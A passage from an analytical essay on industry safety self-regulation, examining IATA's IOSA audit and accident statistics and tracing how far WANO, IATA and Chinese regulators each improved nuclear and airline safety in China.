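| 31 December 2006 | Sign a contract for an audit | 6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2007 | Complete the audit | 3 | 3 |
| 31 December 2008 | Close all findings | 1 | 8 |

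In all, 21 airlines left, and 224 members remained. Mills gives the number that left as 23, but Aviation Week's *Twenty-One Carriers Lose Membership Due To Safety Audit, IATA Says* supports IATA's figure. IATA expelled the last of them, Aeropostal of Venezuela, on 31 March 2009.

The American chemical association, by comparison, says it never expelled a member. But IATA risked less than one might infer from the number of airlines it expelled. Its director general, Giovanni Bisignani, told FlightGlobal that the first six were "very small airlines you probably never heard of".

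IATA also spent money to help weak airlines remain members. It waived its programme fees in 2005 and made the standards free to members and non-members. A $3m scheme, which Mills says aircraft and engine manufacturers funded, paid for training and trial audits that helped 180 airlines prepare. That is only about $17,000 per airline, enough to identify problems but probably not to fix them. In 2009 IATA set aside another $8m to pay for members' audits. Training continued after the deadlines, and *IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA)* (2018), a presentation published by ICAO, reports that more than 30 African airlines had benefited.

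According to IATA, the eight airlines that resigned at the last deadline needed more time to prepare. IATA said in 2009 that it was helping the airlines that had missed the deadline to meet the standard, so leaving the association did not necessarily end an airline's access to help.

IOSA's public registry and the expulsions are features of a certification club. So is the commercial reward, since registered airlines find codesharing partners more easily. The confidential reports and subsidised preparation are closer to a reputation collective. A pure collective would have kept the 21 airlines as members, because a crash by one of them could still frighten passengers after it was expelled. IATA instead used the threat of expulsion to make airlines prepare for the audit. That threat may suit airlines better than nuclear operators, because an airline that loses its partners' trust also loses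 passengers.

### The 2025 accident rates

IATA reports that in 2025 airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on it. The gap was wider between IATA's members (0.72) and all other airlines (3.09).

The registry rates can be rebuilt from the counts in IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). Registered airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents and made about 3.7 times as many flights as the others. Of the 38.7 million flights, they therefore made about 30.5 million, and unregistered airlines about 8.2 million:

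registered: 30 ÷ 30.5 million = 0.98 per million

unregistered: 21 ÷ 8.2 million = 2.55 per million

One more accident would have raised the registered airlines' rate by 0.03 and the unregistered airlines' rate by 0.12. If five of the accidents had happened to registered airlines instead of unregistered ones, the rates would have been 1.15 for registered airlines and 1.94 for unregistered ones, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.6. For the rates to be equal, unregistered airlines would have needed about 13 fewer accidents. Treating accidents as random, independent events gives a 95% range for the true ratio of roughly 1.5 to 4.5. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but one year of data gives only a rough idea of its size.

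Deaths vary much more. IATA measures "fatality risk" by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. In 2024 this was 0.00 per million flights for unregistered airlines and 0.08 for IATA members. In 2025 it rose to 0.45 for unregistered airlines and fell to 0.07 for members. In its fact sheet on the audit, IATA reports that registered airlines had no fatal accidents in 2023 but omits 2024, when unregistered airlines had a lower fatality risk than IATA members.

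### Does the audit make airlines safer?

IATA writes in the same fact sheet that IOSA "is demonstrated to improve safety performance". Its evidence is that airlines outside the registry have averaged almost three times the accident rate of those on it since 2005. But airlines on the registry differ from the others in many ways besides the audit.

IATA's members had a better safety record than the industry as a whole before the audit became compulsory for them. In June 2006, IATA put their accident rate at 0.35 per million flights, "considerably better" than the industry's (IATA 2006). Six months later, 117 of its 250 members had still not been audited. For 2008, when nearly all of them had been, IATA reported a rate of 0.52 for its members and 0.81 worldwide. Rates this low depend on a handful of accidents, so the members' rise from 0.35 to 0.52 doesn't show that the audit failed.

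Aircraft type is another possible explanation. Turboprops, propeller aircraft that often serve short routes and small airports, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. IATA says that unregistered airlines mainly fly turboprops, but jets must have made more than half of those airlines' 8.2 million flights, because IATA's rates imply that all the world's turboprops made only about 3.7 million.

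The next table shows the two types separately for members and non-members. The non-members' rates by type are estimates calculated from IATA's published rates and counts.

| Accidents per million flights, 2025 | IATA members | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.70 | about 2.2 |
| Turboprops | 1.08 | about 7 |
| All | 0.72 | 3.09 |

Members did better with both types of aircraft, so aircraft type explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison for turboprops is weak because members seem to have had only two accidents with them.

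Region could matter more. Over the five years to 2025, African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights, while airlines in North Asia, mostly Chinese ones that have also adopted the audit, averaged 0.18. In 2025, airlines from Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet countries together had 16 accidents in about 5.2 million flights, or 3.1 per million, compared with 1.0 in the rest of the world. If every airline in those three regions were unregistered and the audit had no effect, unregistered airlines would have had a rate of about 2.3, close to the actual 2.55. Many airlines in those regions are registered, so region explains less than this, but it could still explain a lot.

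Differences in national regulation and wealth underlie the regional differences. IATA's analysts cited inadequate regulatory oversight in 12% of the 2025 accidents and airport facilities in 16%. An airline from a rich country with a strict regulator is likely to fly newer aircraft and use better runways, and it can more easily afford to pass an audit.

Expulsion creates a further bias. If 250 airlines of equal size had an average accident rate of 1.0, and the worst 21 had a rate of 4.0, expelling those 21 would lower the members' average to about 0.72 without making any airline safer. The effect on IATA's figures was probably much smaller, since at least the first six airlines expelled were tiny. But the registry has the same bias continuously, because an airline that cannot resolve its audit findings can't get on or stay on.

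The figures are worse for audited airlines outside IATA, of which there were 94 in May 2026. Registered airlines had 30 accidents in 2025, 21 among IATA members and nine among non-members. If every member was on the registry, the registered non-members made about 1.5 million flights and had about six accidents per million flights, more than twice the rate of unregistered airlines. They had only one accident in 2024, and their rate over the two years was about 3.5 per million, compared with 2.5 for unregistered airlines.

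These estimates are rough. IATA says only that every member "capable of being IOSA-audited" is registered, and a few large exceptions would change the result. Registered non-members may have been more dangerous before their audits, particularly if their governments required the audit. Still, if passing the audit were enough to make an airline much safer, these airlines should be noticeably safer than unaudited ones, and they aren't.

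The gap has not grown with time either. *IATA highlights safety margin of audited carriers* (2016), a FlightGlobal article reposted by 50 Sky Shades, gives accident rates for 2010 to 2014 of 1.48 for airlines on the registry and 4.99 for those off it. By 2025 the registered rate had fallen by about a third and the unregistered rate by about half, though the comparison is imperfect because IATA has since changed its definition of an accident. Unregistered airlines may also have benefited from IOSA, because its standards are free to use. As with Responsible Care, comparing members with non-members makes a programme that helps the whole industry look less effective than it is.

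A better test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit. The deadlines of 2006 to 2008 would help, because they forced reluctant airlines to take the audit at about the same time, regardless of their safety plans. IATA's fact sheet does not make this comparison or adjust for region or aircraft type. Mills studied how the audit works alongside government regulation and did not measure its effect on accidents. A before-and-after study would need many airlines and many years, because at one accident per million flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year would have an accident about once a decade.

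### How regulators use the audit

Governments have relied on IOSA without waiting for that evidence. In 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to let American airlines use the audit when checking foreign codesharing partners. Few airlines had been audited by then, so the FAA must have judged IOSA mainly by its standards and methods. In 2006 Chile made the audit a condition of its airline certification, and Egypt required it of every airline registered there. European authorities now use it when they assess foreign airlines, and China's regulator includes it in its guidance on foreign codesharing partners. By the end of 2025, 40 national authorities were using IOSA to supplement their own oversight.

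Mills argues that this works because regulators and airlines both want to prevent accidents, and regulators lack the staff to inspect every airline. Official recognition also made the audit more valuable to airlines, and participation grew after the FAA's decision and again after ICAO called on airlines to adopt formal safety management in 2006. Governments therefore supplied much of the incentive to take part. IATA's threat to expel airlines would have been weaker if registration had brought them only membership.

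Mills also takes regulators' use of IOSA as a sign that the audit is rigorous. That is weak evidence, because a regulator with few inspectors has good reason to accept an audit that somebody else pays for. If the regulator then inspects registered airlines less often, the audit may replace public oversight. This is especially concerning where the regulator is weak, since airlines there may need both the audit and the inspections.

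### Sharing incident reports

IATA's exchange of incident data resembles a reputation collective more than its audit does. In 1991, British Airways started an internal system that let staff report mistakes and near misses without punishment. Other airlines asked to share reports, and a joint exchange opened in 1999. British Airways worried about its legal position if another airline's data became public, so in 2001 it handed the exchange to IATA, which named it STEADES.

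Airlines removed identifying details from their incident reports and sent them every quarter to IATA's STEADES programme. In return, they could compare their incident rates with the industry's. In 2013 STEADES collected more than 160,000 reports from 177 airlines. IATA's present programmes, the Incident Data Exchange and a similar exchange of flight-recorder data, include 252 airlines. The IOSA registry lists 174 of them, which make up about 39% of registered airlines, so an airline can pass the audit without sharing its incident data.

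The exchange can reveal a dangerous trend that no single airline would recognise. For example, it recorded a 193% rise between 2023 and 2025 in reports of "spoofing", in which false satellite signals mislead an aircraft's navigation system.

IATA has kept the reports from the public, partly because they are easy to misread. Reports at British Airways rose from 2,500 in 1992 to more than 8,000 in 1999 as staff came to trust the system, so a rising count may be a good sign. When the European Union decided in 2014 to build a public counterpart, IATA objected that people would report less if regulators could see what they wrote.

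Incidents are far more common than accidents, so these reports could show much sooner whether an airline improves after an audit. But a researcher would need to know which airline sent each report and to separate changes in safety from changes in staff's willingness to report. Airlines contribute because the data are anonymous, but this also prevents outsiders from using the data to test IATA's claim.

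## Tracing influence in China: nuclear power

WANO publishes less about its members than IATA does. *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that every operating reactor belongs to WANO, so researchers cannot compare China's plants with non-members. For these reasons, Ding and Li used process tracing.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing starts from the chain of events that each rival explanation implies. If WANO made a Chinese plant safer, its reviewers must have visited the plant and found a problem, and the managers must have corrected it because of what the reviewers told them. If the government made the plant safer, an order or an official inspection should have come before the correction.

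WANO could hardly have improved a plant that it never visited, so a lack of visits would be strong evidence against its influence. Frequent visits would prove little, because the government might still have caused the improvement. Minutes in which managers agreed to replace a pump because WANO's reviewers had criticised it would be much stronger evidence. But few plants publish their minutes, so failing to find any would be only weak evidence against WANO's influence. Political scientists call the search for visits a "hoop test" and the search for such minutes a "smoking-gun test".

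The difference can be put in numbers. A piece of evidence changes the odds between two explanations, A and B, as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks WANO and the government are equally likely to be the main cause. Frequent visits might have a 95% chance of occurring if WANO was the main cause and, because WANO reviews plants everywhere, an 80% chance if the government was. Finding evidence of frequent visits would therefore raise the probability for WANO only from 50% to 54%. The researcher might have a 30% chance of finding the minutes if WANO was the main cause and a 3% chance if the government was. Finding them would raise the probability for WANO from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, and researchers often disagree about what the real ones should be.

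### Three industries and three tests

Ding and Li studied nuclear power, airlines and chemicals in China. In an interview with the research funder Schmidt Sciences, Ding acknowledged that self-regulation is sometimes only public relations. One of the project's first hypotheses concerned industries whose firms share a reputation.

To find out which kind of association was at work, they used three tests on which the two models disagree.

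| Question | Certification club | Reputation collective |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the association admit? | Firms that meet its standard | Every firm, if possible |
| Who sees how each firm did? | The public learns who passed | Only members |
| Who gets the most attention? | Firms that qualify for the benefits | The weakest firms |

Their sources include interviews, Chinese industry yearbooks, 263 recorded engagements with outside safety bodies and 157 reports on WANO. They admit that they interviewed no Chinese practitioners, the people best placed to say why a plant changed its methods. They also admit that they chose industries in which they already knew that an association had been active and safety had improved. Such cases can show how an association might have helped, but finding out how often associations help would also require studying industries where an association was active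 and safety did not improve.

The three tests distinguish a collective from a club, but an association could pass all three without making any plant safer. To credit WANO with China's record, Ding and Li also have to rule out other causes.

### How good is the safety record?

By the end of 2020, Chinese reactors had operated for a combined 407 years without an event above Level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s. In a 2019 white paper, published by China Daily, the Chinese government made the stronger claim that no event had reached Level 2.

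China's clean record over 407 reactor-years can't show that its plants are safer than average. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactors in more than 18,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 3,600. A fleet with that average risk would have about a 90% chance of running for 407 reactor-years without such an accident. China's record does contradict the prediction that its plants would be especially accident-prone.

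Less serious events would be more informative, but each country rates the severity of its own. If the white paper is right, the 1998 damage to the Qinshan plant was rated no higher than Level 1. The white paper also reports that events at Levels 0 and 1 were becoming less frequent. Plants may have been running better, or staff may have been reporting fewer of these events. A serious accident would be much harder to hide, because neighbouring countries can detect radiation and a long shutdown shows up in electricity output.

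Ding and Li also compare Chinese plants with the rest of the world on WANO's indicators. The share of Chinese results above WANO's top-quarter mark has nearly doubled since 2008. Similarly, according to the white paper, more than 70% of China's indicators were at the world's "advanced" level in 2019. If that level is the top-quarter mark, an average country would have about 25% of its indicators there.

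These figures also rely on data that the operators submit to WANO. WANO's reviewers visit the plants and could notice a badly false figure, which makes the scores more credible than a company's own advertising. However, WANO does not publish a full set of scores by plant, so outsiders mostly see the results that Chinese organisations choose to announce.

China's fleet also grew from 11 reactors in 2008 to 47 by June 2019, so most of the reactors in the later figures were added after 2008. If new reactors of better design scored well from the start, the national share could have doubled without any improvement at the older plants. Following the same 11 reactors over time would show whether the older plants improved.

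More recent scores are higher still. WANO combines a plant's indicators into an index with a maximum of 100. In 2018, 12 Chinese reactors, about a quarter of the fleet, scored 100, according to the white paper. By 2023, 33 of 54 did, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute's (WNTI) *China Country Review* (2025). *China's nuclear sector moves from catching up to global leadership* (Yan, 2026), a state media article, reports that China has ranked first in the world for ten years running. WNTI more cautiously describes China's average as among the leading ones. With so many reactors at the maximum, the index can no longer show which of them are still improving or which have the smallest safety margin.

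### What WANO did in China

Ding and Li count 29 WANO review activities in China between 2016 and 2018, and three by the IAEA. WANO reviews its members on a regular cycle, while the IAEA sends reviewers when a government invites them. For instance, IAEA experts spent 17 days at the San'ao plant in June 2025 at the Chinese government's request, before the plant began operating.

The count makes WANO a better candidate than the IAEA for having changed how Chinese plants work. But this is a hoop test, so passing it keeps WANO's influence plausible without confirming it. The count measures how often reviewers came, not whether they found anything important or whether managers acted on it. It also leaves out inspectors from China's own regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), who are stronger rival candidates than the IAEA.

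Qinshan, the first nuclear plant on the Chinese mainland, is better evidence of what kind of association WANO is. After the plant was damaged in 1998, WANO helped it at once, as a collective would. A certification club would have had little to offer until the plant met the standard again. Still, Qinshan's owners had good reason to repair an expensive reactor even without WANO. One would need to know what WANO's experts contributed that the plant could not have got from Chinese engineers or a foreign supplier before crediting WANO with more than speeding up the recovery.

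WANO also reviewed the Ningde plant, in Fujian province, before it started up. Such reviews cover areas ranging from operators' performance to maintenance and emergency preparedness, according to World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor*. A new plant has no operating record for an association to certify, but an accident in its first year could hurt every other operator. The timing also makes a review's influence easier to trace. If reviewers listed faults and the plant corrected them before loading fuel, that sequence would at least be consistent with the review having caused the corrections.

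In November and December 2020, the operator of the sixth reactor at Tianwan negotiated with WANO's Moscow centre about how to hold such a review under pandemic travel restrictions, with support from China's national nuclear industry association. The review took place from 9 to 20 January 2021. This effort suggests that the operator valued the review or felt unable to start the reactor without it. If it felt unable, it matters whether WANO or the Chinese government had made the review a condition for startup.

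The best evidence on secrecy comes from 2012, when plant rankings were published and then withdrawn. The withdrawal fits a collective better than a certification club, which would have wanted the public to see the rankings. If the operators wanted them withdrawn, they were acting as the theory predicts, but if government officials did, the episode may reveal more about how China controls information than about WANO.

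Chinese operators do talk publicly about their results. The government and state media publicise how many reactors received full marks and the country's overall rank, but do not name the lowest-scoring plants. This protects the industry's shared reputation, as a collective would want. It also makes WANO's scores a kind of public certificate for the whole country, a use that does not quite fit either model.

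WANO's website has a text about China National Nuclear Power, the nuclear power company of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). The text, *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future*, calls China's nuclear safety record "closely related to WANO's support". This testimony from inside the industry partly makes up for the lack of interviews with Chinese practitioners. But a member writing for the association's site is unlikely to write that its reviews made no difference, and the same sentence also credits the industry's own safety culture.

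### Could something else explain the improvement?

The Nuclear Safety Law is the easiest rival explanation to set aside, because it came late. China adopted it in 2017, and it took effect in January 2018, after most of the 407 reactor-years had passed. It covers facility safety, emergency response, inspection, public information and legal liability. In the law's first year, 12 reactors already had full marks. But China regulated its plants long before the law. It set up the NNSA in 1984 and issued regulations for civilian nuclear facilities in 1986, so WANO was not the only possible influence on safety in the years before the law.

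From 2002, the Chinese state also ordered safety reviews of nuclear plants. These are harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement that Ding and Li measure from 2008, because they began before it and had the same aim as WANO's reviews. Timing does not separate the two influences after the Fukushima accident of 2011 either, because WANO increased its reviews while the Chinese government ordered safety checks at every plant and temporarily stopped approving new ones. If the state's reviewers borrowed WANO's methods or standards, WANO would also be responsible for some of their effect.

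China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, may have been stronger than Ding and Li's argument assumes, in which case WANO would explain less of the country's safety record. They find that record puzzling partly because China lacks an independent nuclear regulator, and the NNSA is part of the environment ministry. But in 2025 Mark Foy, formerly Britain's chief nuclear inspector, led an IAEA review and called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted" (China Daily, 2025). He also credited China with "impressive headway" over the previous decade in establishing a capable and independent regulator. The IAEA comes at the government's invitation, so its reviewers may be polite. However, Brandt and Rawski (2019), two economists who study China, also list the strength of its nuclear safety oversight among the industry's surprising features.

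Foreign suppliers taught Chinese operators a great deal. Tianwan uses mostly Russian reactors, and a shift supervisor there said that Russian experts commissioned the first two and the plant's own staff commissioned the next two. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* describes the country as largely self-sufficient in reactor design, though it still uses and adapts Western technology. Suppliers therefore probably explain part of the good early performance of new reactors. They are less likely to explain gains that continued after their experts left, unless those gains came from the reactor design.

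State ownership could replace an association. In the worked example of ten firms, nine had to agree to pay for the tenth firm's $15m improvement. A single owner of all ten would need no agreement, because making the improvement would save it $20m a year. The Chinese state controls the main nuclear companies and could tell a strong plant to send engineers to a weak one. Ownership also overlaps, as at Tianwan, where CNNC owns half and two other state-owned groups own the other half.

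But the state owned the plants in 1998 and 2008 as well, so ownership alone can't explain why they improved afterwards. Chernobyl's operator was also state-owned. Brandt and Rawski find, too, that companies took much of the initiative in an industry that the government seems to dominate. State ownership may matter mainly in combination with WANO, if officials use its scores to judge plant managers. Managers would then be under pressure from the state to score well, much as INPO's grades had more force in the United States when insurers and the NRC backed them.

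International comparisons support the same conclusion. Zhou, Luo and Lee examined how Japan, China and South Korea adopted WANO's practices for training staff and learning from past events. They found that structural barriers stop the three countries from converging, even though their operators all belong to WANO. WANO's influence seems to depend a good deal on each country's institutions.

Ding and Li make a good case that WANO behaves as a reputation collective in China, but a weaker one that it caused the safety gains. WANO may well have contributed, since it visited plants often and helped one in trouble, but each of the known steps would also be likely if the regulator and the state owners were responsible for most of the improvement.

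### Evidence that would settle more

Plant records would help most in tracing WANO's influence. Researchers could compare the problems that WANO's reviewers listed at each plant with those in the NNSA's inspection reports and the state-ordered reviews. If plants often corrected problems that only WANO had found, that would be strong evidence of its influence. WANO would deserve less credit if the NNSA had usually found the same problems earlier.

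The pandemic offers another test, because travel restrictions probably delayed some WANO reviews more than others, for reasons unrelated to how well a plant was run. If the reviews prevent small events, and the NNSA's inspections continued as usual at all plants, such events should have become more common at the plants that waited longer. The effect would be hard to detect in a few dozen reactors. WANO's index would not help because most reactors already score 100, so researchers would need the confidential reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes.

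Interviews might be easier to arrange. A shift supervisor could say which visit the staff prepared for most anxiously, and whose criticism got a budget approved. People tend to tell interviewers what their employers would want them to say, especially in a state-owned company, so researchers would have to ask about specific repairs and check the answers against documents.

### A fleet that has nearly doubled

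China's nuclear industry is now much larger than the one Ding and Li's data describe. It had 32 reactors in 2016. At the end of 2025 it had 59 in commercial operation, with a capacity of 62.5 gigawatts, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026). *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026) reports the NNSA's April 2026 count of 62 operable reactors, 39 under construction and 11 more approved. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) counted 36 under construction in May. The gap may be due to different dates and definitions.

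The industry plans to keep growing quickly. The China Nuclear Energy Association expects 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 200 by 2040, according to Yicai's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030*. Reaching 110 gigawatts would mean adding about nine reactors a year. Xinhua, citing the same association, reports that the industry can build up to 50 reactors at once.

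Outside experts have worried about this pace for a decade. In 2016 an IAEA team found China's regulation effective but warned that it would have to keep up with the nuclear programme (World Nuclear News, *Chinese regulatory system must keep up with growth, says IAEA*, 2016). After its next review, the IAEA (2025) stressed that the regulator's staffing must keep up with the industry. The NNSA's head said in April 2026, according to China Daily, that the safety performance of operating reactors had "consistently remained at world-leading levels". Both views can be correct, because scores describe the reactors already running, while the warnings concern whether there will be enough experienced operators and inspectors for the next forty.

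Governments also review each other's nuclear safety under a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety. China was one of eleven countries that submitted their reports late for the 2026 meeting, according to the treaty's *Summary Report* (2026). A late report leaves other governments less time to study it and ask questions, but it does not indicate that a plant is dangerous.

WANO has responded to China's growth by opening an office in Shanghai. NucNet's *Organisation's members operate around 450 nuclear units in over 30 countries* reports that WANO plans to make it a fifth regional centre, alongside Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, in three stages: a branch with around 40 staff, a support centre managed from London, and a full regional centre, which requires a vote of WANO's members. According to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, the office is in the second stage and has 68 staff. CNNC will host WANO's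 general meeting in Shanghai in 2028.

A nearby office should make it easier to review nine new reactors a year and to help a plant in difficulty, but it may also make the reviews less independent. Much of the value of a peer review comes from the reviewers' independence from the plant's owner, and a Shanghai centre might come to rely on staff from a few Chinese state-owned companies. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive when the office was announced, promised that it would be "international, independent, technology agnostic". Whether it keeps that promise will depend largely on how many of the reviewers it sends to Chinese plants come from abroad.

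## Tracing influence in China: airlines and chemical plants

China's clean record in nuclear power could partly be luck, because its reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. Chinese airlines make millions of flights a year, and they crashed so often in the 1990s that the later improvement is unmistakable. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from IATA and how much from an unusually powerful regulator.

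### How much safer Chinese airlines became

Five crashes in China killed 310 people in the second half of 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*. In June 1994 an airliner crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an because mechanics had reconnected part of the autopilot incorrectly. All 160 people aboard died. *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007) called Chinese airlines in the 1990s arguably the most dangerous in the world.

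Ding and Li measure the improvement by incidents, which are events that may endanger a flight but fall short of an accident. The incident rate fell by about 85%, from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008. Pasztor reported that, by Boeing's calculation, the accident rate of Chinese airlines had also improved, roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s.

Incident rates are hard to compare over time because the regulator keeps changing its definition of an incident. *Research on Cross-Correlation, Co-Integration, and Causality Relationship between Civil Aviation Incident* (2022), a study from the Civil Aviation University of China, reports six revisions by the end of 2020 and more than 500 incidents in 2016. Chinese airlines flew about 10.5 million hours a year between 2016 and 2020, so the 2016 rate was probably around 50 per million hours, well above the 2008 figure. *Association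 rule mining of aircraft event causes based on the Apriori algorithm*, which includes private and other non-airline flying, also found that accidents and incidents increased between 2013 and 2019.

Yet Chinese airlines had no fatal crash in 2016, or for years before and after. The total incident rate is evidently a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, partly because 63% of the 6,357 incidents between 1994 and 2020 had environmental causes such as bad weather. An audit or a stricter regulator could have helped to prevent incidents caused by flight crews, mechanics and air traffic controllers. These became less common over the period, even though airlines flew many more hours.

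The absence of fatal crashes is better evidence. Xinhua's *China's civil air transport sector achieves 10 consecutive years of safe flight* (2021) reports that the sector had flown 89.43 million hours without one by the end of 2020, or about 45 million flights at roughly two hours each. If fatal crashes happened once per ten million flights, the chance of such a run would be only about 1%. However, the official count starts just after a crash that killed 44 people in August 2010, and the run ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern crash killed all 132 people aboard. Even including both crashes, the rate was only about one per 25 million flights.

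### What IATA did and when

China's three big carriers, Air China, China Eastern and China Southern, joined IATA in 1993. Ding and Li trace IATA's influence through its cooperation agreement with the regulator, a 2007 seminar in Beijing and the safety audit, which eight Chinese airlines took in 2005. The agreement followed the crash of a regional jet at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, in November 2004. IATA dates the agreement to 2006 and describes it as an exchange of information and experience in eleven areas, including safety, training and air traffic management.

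Chinese airlines took up the audit early. By May 2007 all nine of IATA's members in mainland China were on the registry, about a year and a half before the final deadline for members. Pasztor wrote that China was a pioneer in letting IATA's specialists audit all its airlines and, in time, release the findings. However, the public can see the registry but not the audit reports.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline to the audit. If the incident rate had fallen by the same percentage every year from 1994 to 2008, it would have reached about 48 by 2004, and seven-eighths of the fall would have come before the audits of 2005. The real decline was surely less regular, but the last crash of those years, at Baotou, also came before the audits.

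IATA membership by itself seems to have done little to improve safety. Air China had been a member for nine years when one of its Boeing 767s hit a hillside near Busan, South Korea, in April 2002, killing 129 people. The pilots had not prepared properly for the approach, and the captain continued to descend after losing sight of the runway. IATA did not yet require its members to pass a safety audit.

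IATA may have done more to keep the airlines safe after 2004. China had 1,039 airliners at the end of 2006, twice as many as ten years earlier, and its traffic was growing at about twice the world's average rate. An industry growing that fast has to promote inexperienced people, and an outside audit could show whether an airline's training and maintenance were keeping up. This is a more modest claim than saying that IATA made a dangerous industry safe.

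IATA's director general, Giovanni Bisignani, made the larger claim in Beijing in May 2007, saying that global standards were "at the core of this success". But he was addressing his hosts and promoting the audit. In the same speech, he described IATA as "encouraging" the Chinese regulator to make the audit part of its own safety oversight. If the regulator had already done so, IATA had good reason to announce it. China's reputation for safe flying was therefore well established before the audit was a settled part of the state's own inspections.

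### A regulator that could stop airlines growing

In the rival account, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) deserves most of the credit. Yasuda writes in *Explaining Policy Failure in China* that by the 1990s it was the only regulator of civil aviation. In May 2002, three weeks after the Busan crash, 112 people died when a passenger started a fire on a China Northern flight near Dalian. The government then replaced the CAAC's head with his deputy, Yang Yuanyuan. Industry sources told Flight International that the order came from the State Council, China's cabinet.

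Yang was an airline pilot who sometimes flew China's president. The leadership told him to bring the airlines up to world safety standards or expect another shake-up. Fuller adds in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that the 2008 Beijing Olympics gave Yang a deadline.

Yang used powers that an industry association does not have. The CAAC temporarily banned Chinese airlines from flying domestic routes after midnight. Yang restricted the creation of new airlines, closed routes and airports, and delayed deliveries of aircraft. He warned airlines that they would lose their licences if they ignored the new standards. The CAAC also raised the experience that pilots needed before they could carry passengers or become captains. To explain why this was needed, Yang told a story about a Boeing 767 whose nose gear collapsed while passengers were boarding in Beijing. Most of the staff involved were trainees.

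William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, thought the limits on growth were decisive. In AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007), he wrote that other countries worried about maintaining standards as they grew, but China held its safety standard constant and let growth vary. Chinese regulators had already slowed growth once, after several accidents about a decade earlier. Ding and Li quote Voss on the effect of IATA's audit, but he did not mention IATA in this column. The column was only one page, so it left out a great deal, but its whole subject was why Chinese airlines had become safe.

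The CAAC's economic powers gave it strong leverage over careless airlines. It could refuse an ambitious airline the aircraft and routes it wanted until the airline improved. IATA's worst penalty was expulsion, after which the airline would have lost some foreign partners but could still have flown within China.

Yasuda also drew more directly on the people involved than Ding and Li, who interviewed no Chinese practitioners. He did more than 200 interviews for a comparison of aviation, finance and food safety, and in aviation he spoke to former regulators, airline executives and pilots. He found that Yang personally made many of the decisions to start or stop trial programmes. The programmes included safety checklists for pilots and ground staff, and pilot training with help from Boeing and foreign airlines. Yasuda does not mention IATA in his account of aviation.

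That omission is only moderate evidence against IATA's influence. Yasuda wanted to explain why a regulator that had made flying safe later failed to reduce delays, so he had little reason to ask about audits. Former officials may also remember their own decisions better than an association's contribution. In an interview for Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures*, he did mention that a "consortium of airlines" had helped, along with Boeing and Airbus, before discussing the CAAC's pilot projects.

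Yasuda's work on delays suggests another reason for the good safety record. The average delay in China was 43 minutes, compared with 27 worldwide. An executive told him that Chinese controllers left about three minutes between aircraft instead of 90 seconds and did not allow parallel landings. The controllers feared losing their jobs if something went wrong. This caution probably prevents some accidents, but it did not come from IATA, which was urging China to use its airspace more efficiently.

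Fear of punishment also makes the incident figures harder to trust. Boeing's chief adviser in China told Yasuda that pilots would not discuss problems because they knew they would be fired. That may be an exaggeration, but some of the fall in incidents blamed on crews could be due to pilots not reporting problems. The adviser's account also suggests that Chinese airlines had not fully adopted IATA's approach to safety, which depends on staff reporting their mistakes.

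### New aircraft, foreign help and UN rules

Chinese airlines also had modern fleets. In 2007 the average airliner in China was 6.3 years old, against 12 worldwide. This must have helped safety, especially as old Soviet designs like the Tupolev that crashed at Xi'an left service. But new aircraft do not prevent bad flying, and they sometimes bring new problems. The jet that crashed at Baotou was one of a new generation of small regional jets. Investigators thought the likely cause was ice on its wings, against which the crew had not taken the necessary precautions.

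Boeing feared that repeated crashes would hurt its sales. Barely a week after the Xi'an crash, it began offering free courses in safety management to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff. It also let pilots use flight simulators for free. Boeing, and later the FAA, the American regulator, helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. After Yang took over in 2002, more than two dozen American companies teamed up to provide technical help, and Chinese officials and managers began spending three months at a time in the United States.

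The FAA could also apply pressure. It was preparing to assess the safety of foreign airlines, and Chinese officials worried that a bad result might lead the United States to restrict Chinese flights. Fuller points out that the FAA might also have discouraged American airlines from working with unsafe Chinese partners. He dates the first advice and training from Boeing, Airbus and the FAA to the mid-1990s, about a decade before IATA's agreement with the CAAC.

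The manufacturers acted partly like a reputation collective, in that they helped weak airlines because a crash would have hurt manufacturers too. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, also set up a permanent training programme in China. But each company was protecting its own sales and didn't need an association to persuade it, so Chinese airlines could have received much of the same help even if IATA had never existed.

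IATA's audit also draws on the standards of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, and those standards already bound China. A Chinese airline that met one of the audit's requirements was often doing what its own government should already have demanded. IATA's distinctive contribution was to send trained outsiders to check that the airline had done it.

### Whether the state used IATA's tools

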